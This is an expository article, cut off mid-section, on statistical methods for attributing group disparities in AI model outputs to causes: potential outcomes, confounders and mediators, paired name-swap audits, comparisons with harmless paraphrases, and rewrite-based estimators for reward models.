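# Causal Attribution of Group Differences in AI Model Outputs

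## What it means to attribute a group difference to a cause

In AI auditing, causal attribution of group differences means finding out why a model responds differently to prompts about different groups of people. Auditors call such a difference in outputs a disparity. The part of a prompt that indicates the group is a group cue, which may be a name, a dialect, a country or an explicit label. But groups also differ in correlated features, such as national income, armed conflict, news coverage or social class, and a model may respond to those instead. The methods for separating the effect of the group cue from the effects of correlated features come mostly from statistics and from older research on discrimination in hiring, lending and criminal justice.

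Suppose a model grants fewer requests for a scarce good from country A than from country B, and country A is also poorer. The model may be reacting to the country itself or to its poverty. The remedy depends on which it is, because deleting country names from the requests won't fix a model that penalizes low incomes stated elsewhere on the form. The same question arises in real audits. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) had models choose which of two academics should receive a paper or dataset. The large models' preference for requesters from the Global South was weak or absent when the two countries had equal incomes.

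### A gap that vanishes within income levels

Suppose the model approves 30% of poor requesters and 70% of rich ones, whatever their country. 80% of requesters in country A are poor, compared with 20% in country B.

| | Share poor | Approval if poor | Approval if rich | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 30% | 70% | 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38% |
| Country B | 20% | 30% | 70% | 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62% |

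The overall gap is 24 percentage points, and the gap within each income level is zero. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) calls the 24 points the mean difference and the zeros the conditional mean difference. The best-known real example of this pattern is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The programs admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants, yet acceptance rates within departments were about equal. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

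The table does not show that the model ignores the requester's country, because two different models could produce it. One uses only the income stated on the form. The other receives forms that don't state income and infers it from the country name, taking 80% of requesters from A to be poor. If we read the table's income levels as the ones the second model infers, every figure stays the same. But changing "A" to "B" on a form has no effect on the first model, while it raises the chance of approval under the second from 38% to 62%.

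### Potential outcomes and estimands

Statisticians make this precise with potential outcomes, the results that one and the same case would have under each value of the thing in question. Write $Y_i(A)$ for the decision on request $i$ if the form names country A, and $Y_i(B)$ for the decision if it names B. The effect of the country name on that request is the difference between them. The average treatment effect is the mean of that difference over all the requests:

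$$\text{ATE} = E[\,Y_i(A) - Y_i(B)\,]$$

A researcher studying people usually sees only one of the two outcomes for each person, because repeatable tests on the same individuals are rarely feasible (Pearl, 2013, *Direct and Indirect Effects*). With a language model, an auditor can submit the same request twice, once with each country, and observe both outcomes. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) uses this property to build test data for causal methods. Because outputs can vary from run to run, the auditor usually compares probabilities of approval, estimated by repeating each prompt. The auditor can then report effects for single requests as well as the average, which matters when a country name helps some requests and hurts others.

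An auditor may not be able to rely on a model's own explanations of its choices. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick the woman when asked which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. Its explanations cited skills and age but never mentioned gender.

The definition also limits what an audit can measure. An old saying in statistics is "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can reassign a person's race or birthplace. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual solution, which is to study the effect of perceived race, since a researcher can alter it by changing the name on an application. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. In the country example, then,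 the audit measures the effect of the words "country A" on the model, rather than the effect of having been born there.

Before choosing a method, the auditor needs an estimand, the exact quantity the study sets out to measure. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) recommends defining it without referring to a statistical model. For example, the auditor could replace the vague question "How much does the country matter?" with "the average change in the probability of approval, over this year's requests, when the form names country A instead of country B and all other text stays the same."

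*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) shows that one randomized experiment can support a family of causal estimands, and that the choice among them can change the result. An all-else-equal effect gives people of every race the same mix of other traits, while a within-race effect lets those traits vary with race as they do in society. Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters showed no preference for Hispanic candidates under the all-else-equal effect, but a positive one under the within-race effect. The country example also gives different results if every form states an income. The effect is zero when income is held equal, and 24 points when forms typical of A are compared with forms typical of B. An auditor who has not committed to one estimand beforehand can report whichever number looks better.

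### Three problems that share the name "confounding"

In a causal diagram of this case, one arrow runs directly from the country cue to the model's decision. Another path runs from the cue to the income the model infers, and from there to the decision. The requester's actual wealth has one arrow to the cue and one to the decision.

Actual wealth, drawn this way, is a confounder, a factor that influences both which group a case falls in and the outcome. If rich people from A can move to B and apply from there, wealth helps determine which country appears on the form. It also affects the decision through other details on the form, such as a job or an address. Records of real cases will then show a link between country and approval even if the country name has no effect. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives a hiring example in which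 social and economic status affects both a candidate's political beliefs and the chance of selection, so a system can look politically biased when it is not.

Causation may also run the other way, with living in A making people poor. Whether to adjust for income then depends on when it is fixed. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues study prosecutors who read police reports and decide whether to bring charges. A report may already reflect a police officer's reaction to race, but its contents are fixed before the prosecutor reads it, so an analyst who wants to measure the prosecutor's own reaction should adjust for them. Similarly, income on a form is fixed before a model reads the form, so an analyst who wants to measure the model's own reaction to where people live should adjust for income.

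Prompts written by the auditor can have a different problem, bundled cues, which convey other things besides the group. If the auditor signals country A with a typical first name, the name also conveys a gender and perhaps a religion, and it may be rare in the model's training data. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes both the variable of interest and the words that express it, and the same variable can be worded in many ways. The choice of wording can determine the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports cases in which one cue made a model appear to favor Black users and another cue made it appear to do the reverse.

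The income that a model infers from the country name is a mediator, a factor through which the cue acts. A mediator doesn't invalidate the experiment, because the country name still caused the change in the decision. Models differ in how readily they make such inferences. *AgentFairBench* (2026) found that the share of Black-coded names read as lower-status ranged from 0% to 93% across models.

The line between a bundled cue and a mediator is not always sharp. One rough test is to change the wording while keeping the group the same. Anything that appears only under some wordings belongs to the bundle, and anything that attaches to country A under every wording is a candidate mediator. Beyond that, the distinction depends on the estimand. An auditor interested in the bare label will regard inferred income as contamination, while one interested in everything the label sets off will regard it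 as the mechanism. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) notes that "One person's mediator is another person's causal object of interest." Usage in the literature is loose enough to cause confusion. For example, Binkyte and colleagues class the Berkeley departments as mediators in one passage and describe the case as confounding in another.

The distinction matters most when an auditor assigns the cue at random. Random assignment removes any effect of actual wealth on which country appears on the form, along with all confounding of that kind, but it does not address bundled cues or mediators. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) analyzes this problem for human respondents. Calling a hypothetical country "a democracy" also changes people's beliefs about where it is, because democracies are more common in Europe. If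 respondents update in this way, the factors that distort observational studies of democracy also distort the experiment, through respondents' beliefs. The paper found evidence that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments it reviewed. Stating background details in the text helped with those details and closely correlated ones, but not with others. For the country example, this suggests that stating an income in each prompt will deal with inferred income but may not deal with inferred conflict or corruption.

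Conversations add a further complication because people influence how a chatbot responds to them. Fresh and Shin imagine an experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A therapist soon makes the uncivil chatbot more civil, while an internet troll makes it less so. The experiment identifies the effect of being assigned to the uncivil chatbot but not the effect of incivility itself, since the amount of incivility each person encountered depended on who they were.

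### Known inputs and past decisions

Auditors of AI models have a large advantage over people who study human decisions. A manager who interviews a candidate notices things that no file records. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) observes that a model that keeps no memory between sessions responds only to its input and its own internal randomness. If the auditor knows the full input, no unseen attribute of the person can affect the output. D'Alessandro and colleagues conclude that for such a system the conditional mean difference, taken over all the inputs, equals the causal difference. The auditor can take representative cases, set the protected attribute to each value in turn, and average the change in output.

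That reasoning fits a classifier with a separate column for group membership better than it fits a language model, because the column can be changed on its own. In a prompt, the country name is part of the text, and changing it also changes the associations the model draws on. The full input also has to mean everything the model receives, including hidden instructions, retrieved documents and stored facts about the user.

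An analyst studying past decisions may lack information that influenced them. In an example from Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, prosecutors may have read witness statements that the analyst never saw. If those statements were more common in the files of white suspects, the analyst would mistake their effect for an effect of race. Logs of model use have a similar weakness. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* considers users whose unrecorded circumstances influence both which model they choose and their outcomes, so a simple comparison of models partly reflects differences between their users.

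### What an audit can ask

An auditor who controls the cue has three things to find out: the cue's total effect, the part of that effect that does not run through a given feature, and which feature the rest runs through. $Y(c, m)$ is the decision when the prompt names country $c$ and the model treats the requester's income as $m$. $M(c)$ is the income the model infers from $c$ when the prompt does not state income.

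The total effect is the easiest to measure. The auditor swaps the country names and counts approvals:

$$\text{TE} = E[Y(A, M(A))] - E[Y(B, M(B))]$$

For the model that guesses income from the country, this is 38% minus 62%, or −24 points.

The part that does not run through income is a direct effect, and Pearl distinguishes two kinds. A controlled direct effect fixes income at some level $m$, for instance by stating it in the prompt. A natural direct effect changes the country but leaves inferred income as it would have been under B:

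$$\text{CDE}(m) = E[Y(A, m)] - E[Y(B, m)]$$
$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(A, M(B))] - E[Y(B, M(B))]$$

Pearl connects the natural direct effect to discrimination law, quoting a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. In the example, both direct effects are zero.

The controlled and natural direct effects differ when the model treats income differently depending on the country. If the model approves only 50% of rich requesters from A and every other rate stays the same, the controlled direct effect is zero for the poor and −20 points for the rich. The natural direct effect is −16 points, because 80% of requesters from B count as rich. Overall approval for A drops to 34%, which makes the total effect −28 points.

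What income carries is the natural indirect effect. The prompt still names B, but inferred income takes the values it would have had under A:

$$\text{NIE} = E[Y(B, M(A))] - E[Y(B, M(B))]$$

This is −24 points in both versions of the example. In the altered version, an auditor who subtracted the direct effect from the total would get −12. The two methods give different results because the penalty applies only to rich requesters from A, and few requesters from A count as rich.

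Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. *PopResume* (2026) estimated that race had a direct effect of +0.552 and an indirect effect of −0.964 on how Llama-3.1-8b-instruct screened software developers, for a total of −0.412. In hiring data simulated by Binkyte and colleagues, employers hired liberals 8.4 points less often than conservatives, but the total effect of being liberal was +2.7 points. Gains through other features, chiefly community service, outweighed a direct penalty of 11.7 points.

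Dividing an indirect effect among several features is even harder, because the features often affect one another. In an example from Binkyte and colleagues, race affects hiring through both social status and education. Because status also affects education, the share of the effect that passes through each cannot be determined. Armed conflict and national income probably pose the same problem, since war makes countries poorer. An auditor may be able to estimate only their combined share.

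## Changing one attribute in the prompt and comparing it with harmless edits

A substitution audit measures the total effect of a group cue by swapping the cue and comparing the outputs. It needs little more than a set of texts and access to the model. The hard part is deciding how large a change in output counts as evidence, because edits unrelated to any group also change a language model's output.

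### The procedure

The auditor starts with base texts, such as loan applications or patient notes, that resemble what the model will handle in practice. These texts must leave the model something to decide. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, ran a pilot in which each case stated the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models returned that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of responses. An audit built on those cases would have found equal treatment only because the models were copying the rating.

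Next, the auditor marks the cue slot, which is every place where the text reveals the group. In a résumé, this includes the name, pronouns and titles, and perhaps a women's college or a mention of a husband. Putting "Emily" and "she" in one copy and "Greg" and "he" in another produces a minimal pair, two prompts that are identical except for the group cue. Using several names per group helps separate the effect of the group from the effect of one name. It also helps to ask the model separately which race or gender it infers, since a finding of no disparity means little if the model never detected the cue.

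The auditor then runs both prompts several times. If $\bar{Y}_i(A)$ and $\bar{Y}_i(B)$ are the shares of approvals for text $i$ under the two cues, the paired difference and the estimated effect over $N$ texts are

$$d_i = \bar{Y}_i(A) - \bar{Y}_i(B), \qquad \widehat{\text{TE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

Pairing removes the effect of whatever the two copies share, such as the strength of the application. Some systems also let the auditor fix the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, and using the same seed for both copies can remove more of the noise. Each prompt should normally contain one candidate, because the order of listing can affect the choice when there are two.

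Treating repeated runs of the same text as independent overstates the precision of the result. Suppose an auditor has 100 texts and runs each pair ten times, which gives 1,000 differences. If the ten differences from each text have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what 1,000 independent differences would give, so the audit gives about as much information as 182 independent pairs. Clustering the standard errors by text accounts for this correlation. The main part of the pain study's first experiment drew 30 or 60 pairs per comparison from six cases. A test that reverses the signs of the six cases' average differences has only 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, so its smallest two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, and no result could have survived a correction for seven comparisons, however many times the models answered.

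Names raise the same problem. An audit that tries two names per group on a thousand texts has still sampled only two names per group. When the same names recur across texts, the auditor can cluster both ways, subtracting the part of the variance that would otherwise count twice:

$$V = V_{\text{text}} + V_{\text{name}} - V_{\text{text and name}}$$

### From employers to language models

Social scientists and government agencies have used this design, called a "correspondence experiment", for at least fifty years to study housing and criminal charges as well as jobs. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés that were identical except for the names. Résumés with White-sounding names received more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

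An employer who received one résumé twice under two names would probably notice. A model without memory will not, so audits of models can use exact pairs in large numbers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 Black-White résumé pairs per model and defines the callback gap in percentage points:

$$\Delta_{\text{race}} = [\hat{P}(\text{yes} \mid \text{White}) - \hat{P}(\text{yes} \mid \text{Black})] \times 100$$

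For their 2024 hiring audit, Gaebler and colleagues obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. Each model read a job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, then summarized the candidate's qualifications and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

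The comparison of real applicants was largely inconclusive. GPT-3.5 gave the top score more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to White ones, but it gave scores of 4 or above more often to White applicants. The estimates were imprecise, and the groups might have differed in their qualifications.

The researchers therefore made eight copies of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, for a total of 6,408. They used North Carolina voter records to find twenty full names that strongly signalled each combination. They changed pronouns and titles to match, replaced each applicant's college with one chosen at random from three similar Texas universities, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a wife. When asked for each applicant's race and gender, the models in most cases gave the intended identity more than 90%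 of the time.

The audit covered eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two from Mistral and four versions of Claude. They rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. Mistral's models showed smaller racial gaps. The paper plots these differences on an axis from −0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations of the ratings, so "moderate" here means small in absolute terms. The standard errors are clustered by application but not by name, although with twenty names per group, one unusual name could not have moved the averages far.

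The researchers then varied the setup, using GPT-3.5 only. They reworded the instructions four times by translating them into another language and back. They also left out the interviews, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time, but it may not hold for other tasks, since similar audits have found disparities in the opposite direction.

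The gap persisted when the surrounding text changed, but these checks do not measure how far the ratings would have moved if the researchers had arbitrarily replaced a few words of each application.

### Harmless edits as a comparison

Models often change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without altering its meaning. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit is a compound treatment, and this sensitivity to wording shows their point in practice. The effect of "gender" on the output may differ from one wording to the next, so it has no single value.

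An auditor could specify the edit so narrowly that only one version exists, or show that the effect is stable across many versions. Yang and colleagues instead estimate an average effect and compare it with the effect of a harmless edit, one that keeps the prompt's meaning. They attribute a change in output to the group only if it exceeds the change the harmless edit produces.

The attribute change and the harmless edit need to be similar in size. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrases that changed 5% of a prompt's tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads) flipped 6% of answers on whether patients could manage at home, while paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. A short gender swap could therefore look harmless next to a long paraphrase even if gender affects the answers, and a long rewrite could look harmful next to a short paraphrase only because it changes more of the prompt.

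Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 paraphrase each text until the share of changed tokens came within half a percentage point of the target. If 50 attempts failed, they kept the closest paraphrase that did not exceed it. For one patient's message, the gender swap changed 1 of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase turned "somewhat intense ache" into "fairly intense ache."

### Four ways to measure a change

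The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the edit changes the model's answer. It is easy to understand, but it misses any shift in probability that leaves the more likely answer the same. Suppose the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 when the group cue changes. "Yes" is still the more likely answer, so this doesn't count as a flip. But if the system samples its answers, the chance of a "no" has tripled, from 5% to 15%. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49, however, counts as a flip even though the probability has barely changed.

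The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing the probabilities themselves. Let $P$ be the model's distribution over answers before the edit, $Q$ the distribution after it, and $M$ the average of the two:

$$\text{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, $M$ is 0.90 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no", and the divergence is about 0.021. Calculating it directly requires the model's probability for each answer. Some companies do not provide these probabilities, but an auditor can estimate them by sampling many answers.

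Each text now has two divergences, one between the original $p_i$ and the group edit $p_i'$ and one between the original and the harmless edit $p_i''$. The paired test takes the difference between them and asks whether its average is above zero:

$$\Delta_i = \text{JSD}(p_i, p_i') - \text{JSD}(p_i, p_i''), \qquad t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the $\Delta_i$. A flip rate is one number for the whole dataset rather than one per text, so Yang and colleagues test flip rates by resampling the texts 1,000 times.

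Neither measure says which group the model favors. For that they use a signed regression coefficient. Let $y_i'$ and $y_i''$ be the log-odds of a given answer after the group edit and after the harmless edit. Let $g_i$ be +1 if the edit made the person female and −1 if it made the person male:

$$y_i' - y_i'' = \beta g_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,(y_i' - y_i'')$$

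Random shifts tend to cancel in this average, while a consistent preference remains. In the example above, the log-odds of "yes" fall from 2.94 to 1.73. If the cue had changed from male to female and the harmless edit had no effect, that text would contribute −1.21 to the average.

### What beat the comparison and what did not

Yang and colleagues first swapped the patient's gender in 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical question set, after removing questions where gender was clinically relevant. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after paraphrasing, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase comparison, a reader might have concluded that the model was highly sensitive to gender.

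In a larger DeepSeek model, with 70 billion parameters, gender swaps flipped 7.4% of answers and paraphrases flipped 6.0%, a small but significant difference (p = 0.038). Jensen-Shannon divergence led to the same conclusions for both models. The comparison with paraphrases removed the apparent gender effect in the smaller model, but a modest effect remained in the larger one.

The second dataset came from the MedPerturb paper, which had reported that models were more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues reran 100 of its cases on two Llama models, with four kinds of edit, three treatment questions and five measures, for 120 tests in total. Only five showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five involved exaggerated, "colorful" language on the smaller model, not gender edits.

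A test this strict might miss real effects, so the researchers also tried it on a question where gender should obviously change the answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped 87% of the time on the smaller model and 96% on the larger one, far more often than with harmless edits. Raising the patient's age by one year had almost no effect on the answer.

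The method found a clear gender bias when two Qwen models classified people in Bias-in-Bios, a set of professional biographies, as professors or nurses. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by about 40%. Yet for the larger model, the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases, because the models were so confident about most biographies that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate showed no statistically significant bias in the 8-billion-parameter model (p = 0.09), but the divergence and the regression did.

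The evidence from Q-Pain is harder to interpret. This set of 50 pain cases had earlier revealed racial disparities in GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between race and gender groups, with Asian men denied treatment most often. In four of those five, paraphrasing the case also produced a significant change. Adding an irrelevant sentence produced a significant change in all eight tests.

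That casts doubt on race as the explanation, but two significant effects can still differ from each other. The signed regression is more informative because it compares the racial edit directly with the paraphrase. It showed no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients in GPT-2 or in two Qwen models. With the added sentence as the comparison, GPT-2 showed a disadvantage for Asian patients, so the result depended on the choice of harmless edit.

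### Fair comparisons and null results

For a fair comparison, the harmless edit must match the number of tokens and preserve the information relevant to the decision. For example, "fairly intense" may suggest worse pain than "somewhat intense," and a triage model could reasonably respond to that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases may alter the meaning of clinical texts. If they do, the paraphrases change the outputs too much, and the group edit needs a larger effect than it should to stand out.

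Paraphrases can also fall outside the matching tolerance because they are too short. This happened to 153 of the 196 paraphrases for edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens. Most of these edits added uncertain or colorful language, so the comparison behind the one positive finding on MedPerturb was somewhat easier to pass than it should have been. The gender swaps were short, and 98% of their paraphrases matched.

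Rerunning the identical prompt is a weaker comparison than paraphrasing it, because reruns capture only the model's randomness. In MedPerturb, the effect of the edit exceeded that randomness in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. The two comparisons also used different statistical tests, so the stricter comparison may not account for all 12.

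A group can affect the output even when swapping it doesn't move the output detectably more than a harmless edit does. The sample may be too small, since 100 cases may not be enough to detect a small effect. The test also compares the total amount of movement and ignores its direction. Suppose a gender swap always lowers the log-odds of approval by 0.5, and any rewording, including the swap, adds a random shift with a standard deviation of 2. The average squared shift is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 after a gender swap and 4 after a paraphrase. With 400 texts and normally distributed noise, the difference of 0.25 is only about 0.6 standard errors above zero, while the signed average shift, measured against the same paraphrases, is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. The divergence behaves much like a squared shift when changes are small, so it can miss a steady bias that the regression would detect.

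Yang and colleagues also used DiscrimEval, an Anthropic benchmark that asks models for yes-or-no decisions about people described by race, gender and age. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios. None of the 14 group contrasts had a detectably larger effect than paraphrasing the prompt. But Yang and colleagues used only tests that ignore the direction of a change here, because they judged that the regression did not fit this design as well. The result therefore shows that paraphrases moved the answers about as much as changing the group did, but not whether they moved them as consistently in favor of one group.

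A consistent direction of change is not a complete safeguard either, because adding the same word to every prompt can itself push every answer the same way, as the added sentence did in Q-Pain. Varying the wording and the names reduces this risk. Audits that rewrite whole texts need a stronger remedy, such as rewriting each text twice so that the rewriter's side effects cancel out.

### Separating names from gender in emergency triage

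In their clinical audit *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of emergency cases from hospital records in Boston. The cases in each pair differed in the patient's gender and first name, with both names from the same racial group. Five models rated each case from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The study reports how often the two ratings differed and the ratio of differences that disadvantaged the woman to those that disadvantaged the man.

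In a separate "blind" condition, the researchers deleted the patient's name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral. The two halves of a pair should then be identical, so a flip suggests that the model gave different answers to the same text. The table's last column combines the flip rate with the ratio to give the net share of pairs that went against the woman. A negative figure means that more pairs went against the man.

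| Model | Flips after gender and name swap | Flips in blind condition | Woman-to-man ratio | Net share against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8% |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because every flip rate after the swap exceeded the 5% threshold they had set in advance. This is doubtful for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, which flipped about as often or more often in the blind condition, where the pairs no longer contained a gender. The study measured rerun noise directly only for Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 ratings.

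DeepSeek's bias against women is nevertheless hard to dismiss. Its ratio was 2.15 with the gender cue and 1.00 without it, and among patients with chest pain, 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. The direction of the flips is much better evidence of gender bias than the flip rate, which is almost uninformative. Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate but a much smaller net effect, in the opposite direction.

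The researchers separated the two parts of the swap for DeepSeek and Gemini. When they changed DeepSeek's gender words and kept the name, the ratio was 1.57. When they replaced the name with another from the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah," 9.9% of ratings flipped, about equally in each direction (a ratio of 1.02). A same-group name swap is a good harmless edit for a name audit because it changes the same kind of word in the same place as the swap being tested. The full swap's ratio of 2.15 may be higher because its gender cue is clearer, since changing only the gender words produces male patients named Keisha.

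Gemini's results look stranger, because changing the gender words alone flipped 19.2% of ratings and changing the name alone flipped 18.5%, while changing both flipped only 11.7%. When only the gender words changed, the ratio favored neither gender. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name makes the model's response more stable, and that the bias arises from the combination of name and gender. But they ran these follow-up tests through a different provider from the main Gemini experiment. If they compared the new ratings with the original ones, differences between the providers would have added flips to every follow-up condition. A third condition, which removed the name and gender but kept the age, flipped a similar share, 18.0%. DeepSeek's breakdown is more trustworthy because all its tests used one provider.

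### Several names and a margin for "no difference"

The November 2026 pain study addressed several of these weaknesses. After the pilot, Young and Matthews compared White men with seven other combinations of race and sex, stating the identity in some prompts and giving only a name in others. They matched the prompts by case and, where the system allowed it, by seed. They also measured how often each model changed its answer when only the seed changed. The larger of the two experiments covered 24 configurations of 17 models and included the 50 Q-Pain cases, with the case as the unit of analysis.

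None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant after correction within a single model, and all six favored Black patients. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt with a new seed. The median difference was half a percentage point.

To support a claim of no meaningful difference, an auditor has to rule out differences above some margin. Young and Matthews required the whole 90% confidence interval to fall within that margin. By that standard, every difference in rated pain was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale, and on the Q-Pain cases 237 of 238 were smaller than a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids was weaker because only 170 of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid fell within five percentage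 points. Many models also offered one in nearly every case, which left little room for a disparity to appear.

Using a single name per group is risky. For example, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men. The study used two White male names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On average, the other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, but an audit that used only Greg Baker could easily have reported a racial disparity.

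### Spelling, tokens and name frequency

Names also differ in ways that have no social meaning. A common name may be a single token while a rare one is split into several, and the common name appears far more often in the training data. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) examined these differences in ColBERTv2, a model that ranks documents for search. Kong made 55,440 name swaps in short professional profiles, using 60 names and 14 templates. Because the swaps share those names and templates, Kong warns against treating them as independent.

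ColBERTv2 matches each token in the search query with the most similar token in the document and adds up the matches. Kong could therefore split the effect of a name swap exactly among the words of the query. If $c_i(D)$ is the best match for query token $i$ in document $D$, then

$$S(D_A) - S(D_B) = \sum_i \,[\,c_i(D_A) - c_i(D_B)\,]$$

For the query "Who is an experienced doctor?", the profile's total score was 0.250 lower with the name Neha than with Jasmine. Neha slightly raised the part of the score from "doctor" and lowered the part from "who". Across the full set, changing the name affected the scores from words such as "who" and "is" 1.44 times as strongly as those from words such as "experienced" and the name of the profession.

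To check whether that pattern indicates bias, Kong compared it with the effects of other edits. Name swaps changed the total score by 11% on average, swaps of invented strings by 14% and swaps of numbers by 1.5%. The invented strings and the numbers also produced a stronger response in words like "who" and "is". These comparisons are rough, with only five swap pairs for each kind of edit, but they give no reason to think the pattern is specific to identity.

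Kong also tried to predict each name's effect on those words from the other 59 names. Race and gender labels explained 11% of the variation, short sequences of letters explained 13%, and the two together explained 19%. Spelling and group membership overlap, so we can't tell from these figures which one the model responds to. The study did not control for how common each name was. To rule out frequency and tokenization, an auditor can choose names that match on both across groups, and also swap names within each group to see how much the output still changes.

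## Rewriting whole texts and cancelling the rewriter's side effects

An auditor can change "he" to "she" without altering any other word, but changing tone, dialect or sentiment requires rewriting the whole text, because these depend on vocabulary, grammar and punctuation throughout. To test whether a model treats polite requests better than blunt ones, for example, someone has to rewrite each request. Auditors usually have a language model do this, with instructions to change only the tone.

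A model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to shorten film reviews, and it also removed stray HTML tags. When they asked it to change how reviews began, it also corrected typos. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared 91,953 rewritten abstracts from 23 model versions with the originals. The rewrites stayed close in overall meaning but lost some numerals and capitalized terms, and the number lost varied by version. A rewritten loan application could lose the applicant's income in the same way.

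A study that compares originals with rewrites credits the effects of all these changes to the attribute. For example, *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) rephrased impolite prompts as polite ones to learn how politeness affects the length of a model's response. If the rewriter also made the prompts longer or clearer, the estimate includes the effects of those changes.

### The naive, single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimators

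RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) is a method for finding out what affects a reward model's scores. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model, so the reward model's preferences can spread to it. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning made responses depend more on irrelevant demographic information, partly because the reward model reacted to demographic cues in the prompt. RATE works for any model that turns text into a number, so an auditor could replace the reward with the log-odds of approving a loan.

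Let $R(x_i, y_i)$ be the reward for response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$, and let $w_i$ be 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it does not. The naive estimator compares the average rewards of the two kinds of response:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i, y_i)$$

If helpful responses tend to be long, a reward model that scores responses only by length will appear to reward helpfulness, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

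The single-rewrite estimator compares each response with a rewritten version of itself. Write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for the text the rewriter produces when told to give $y$ the attribute value $w$:

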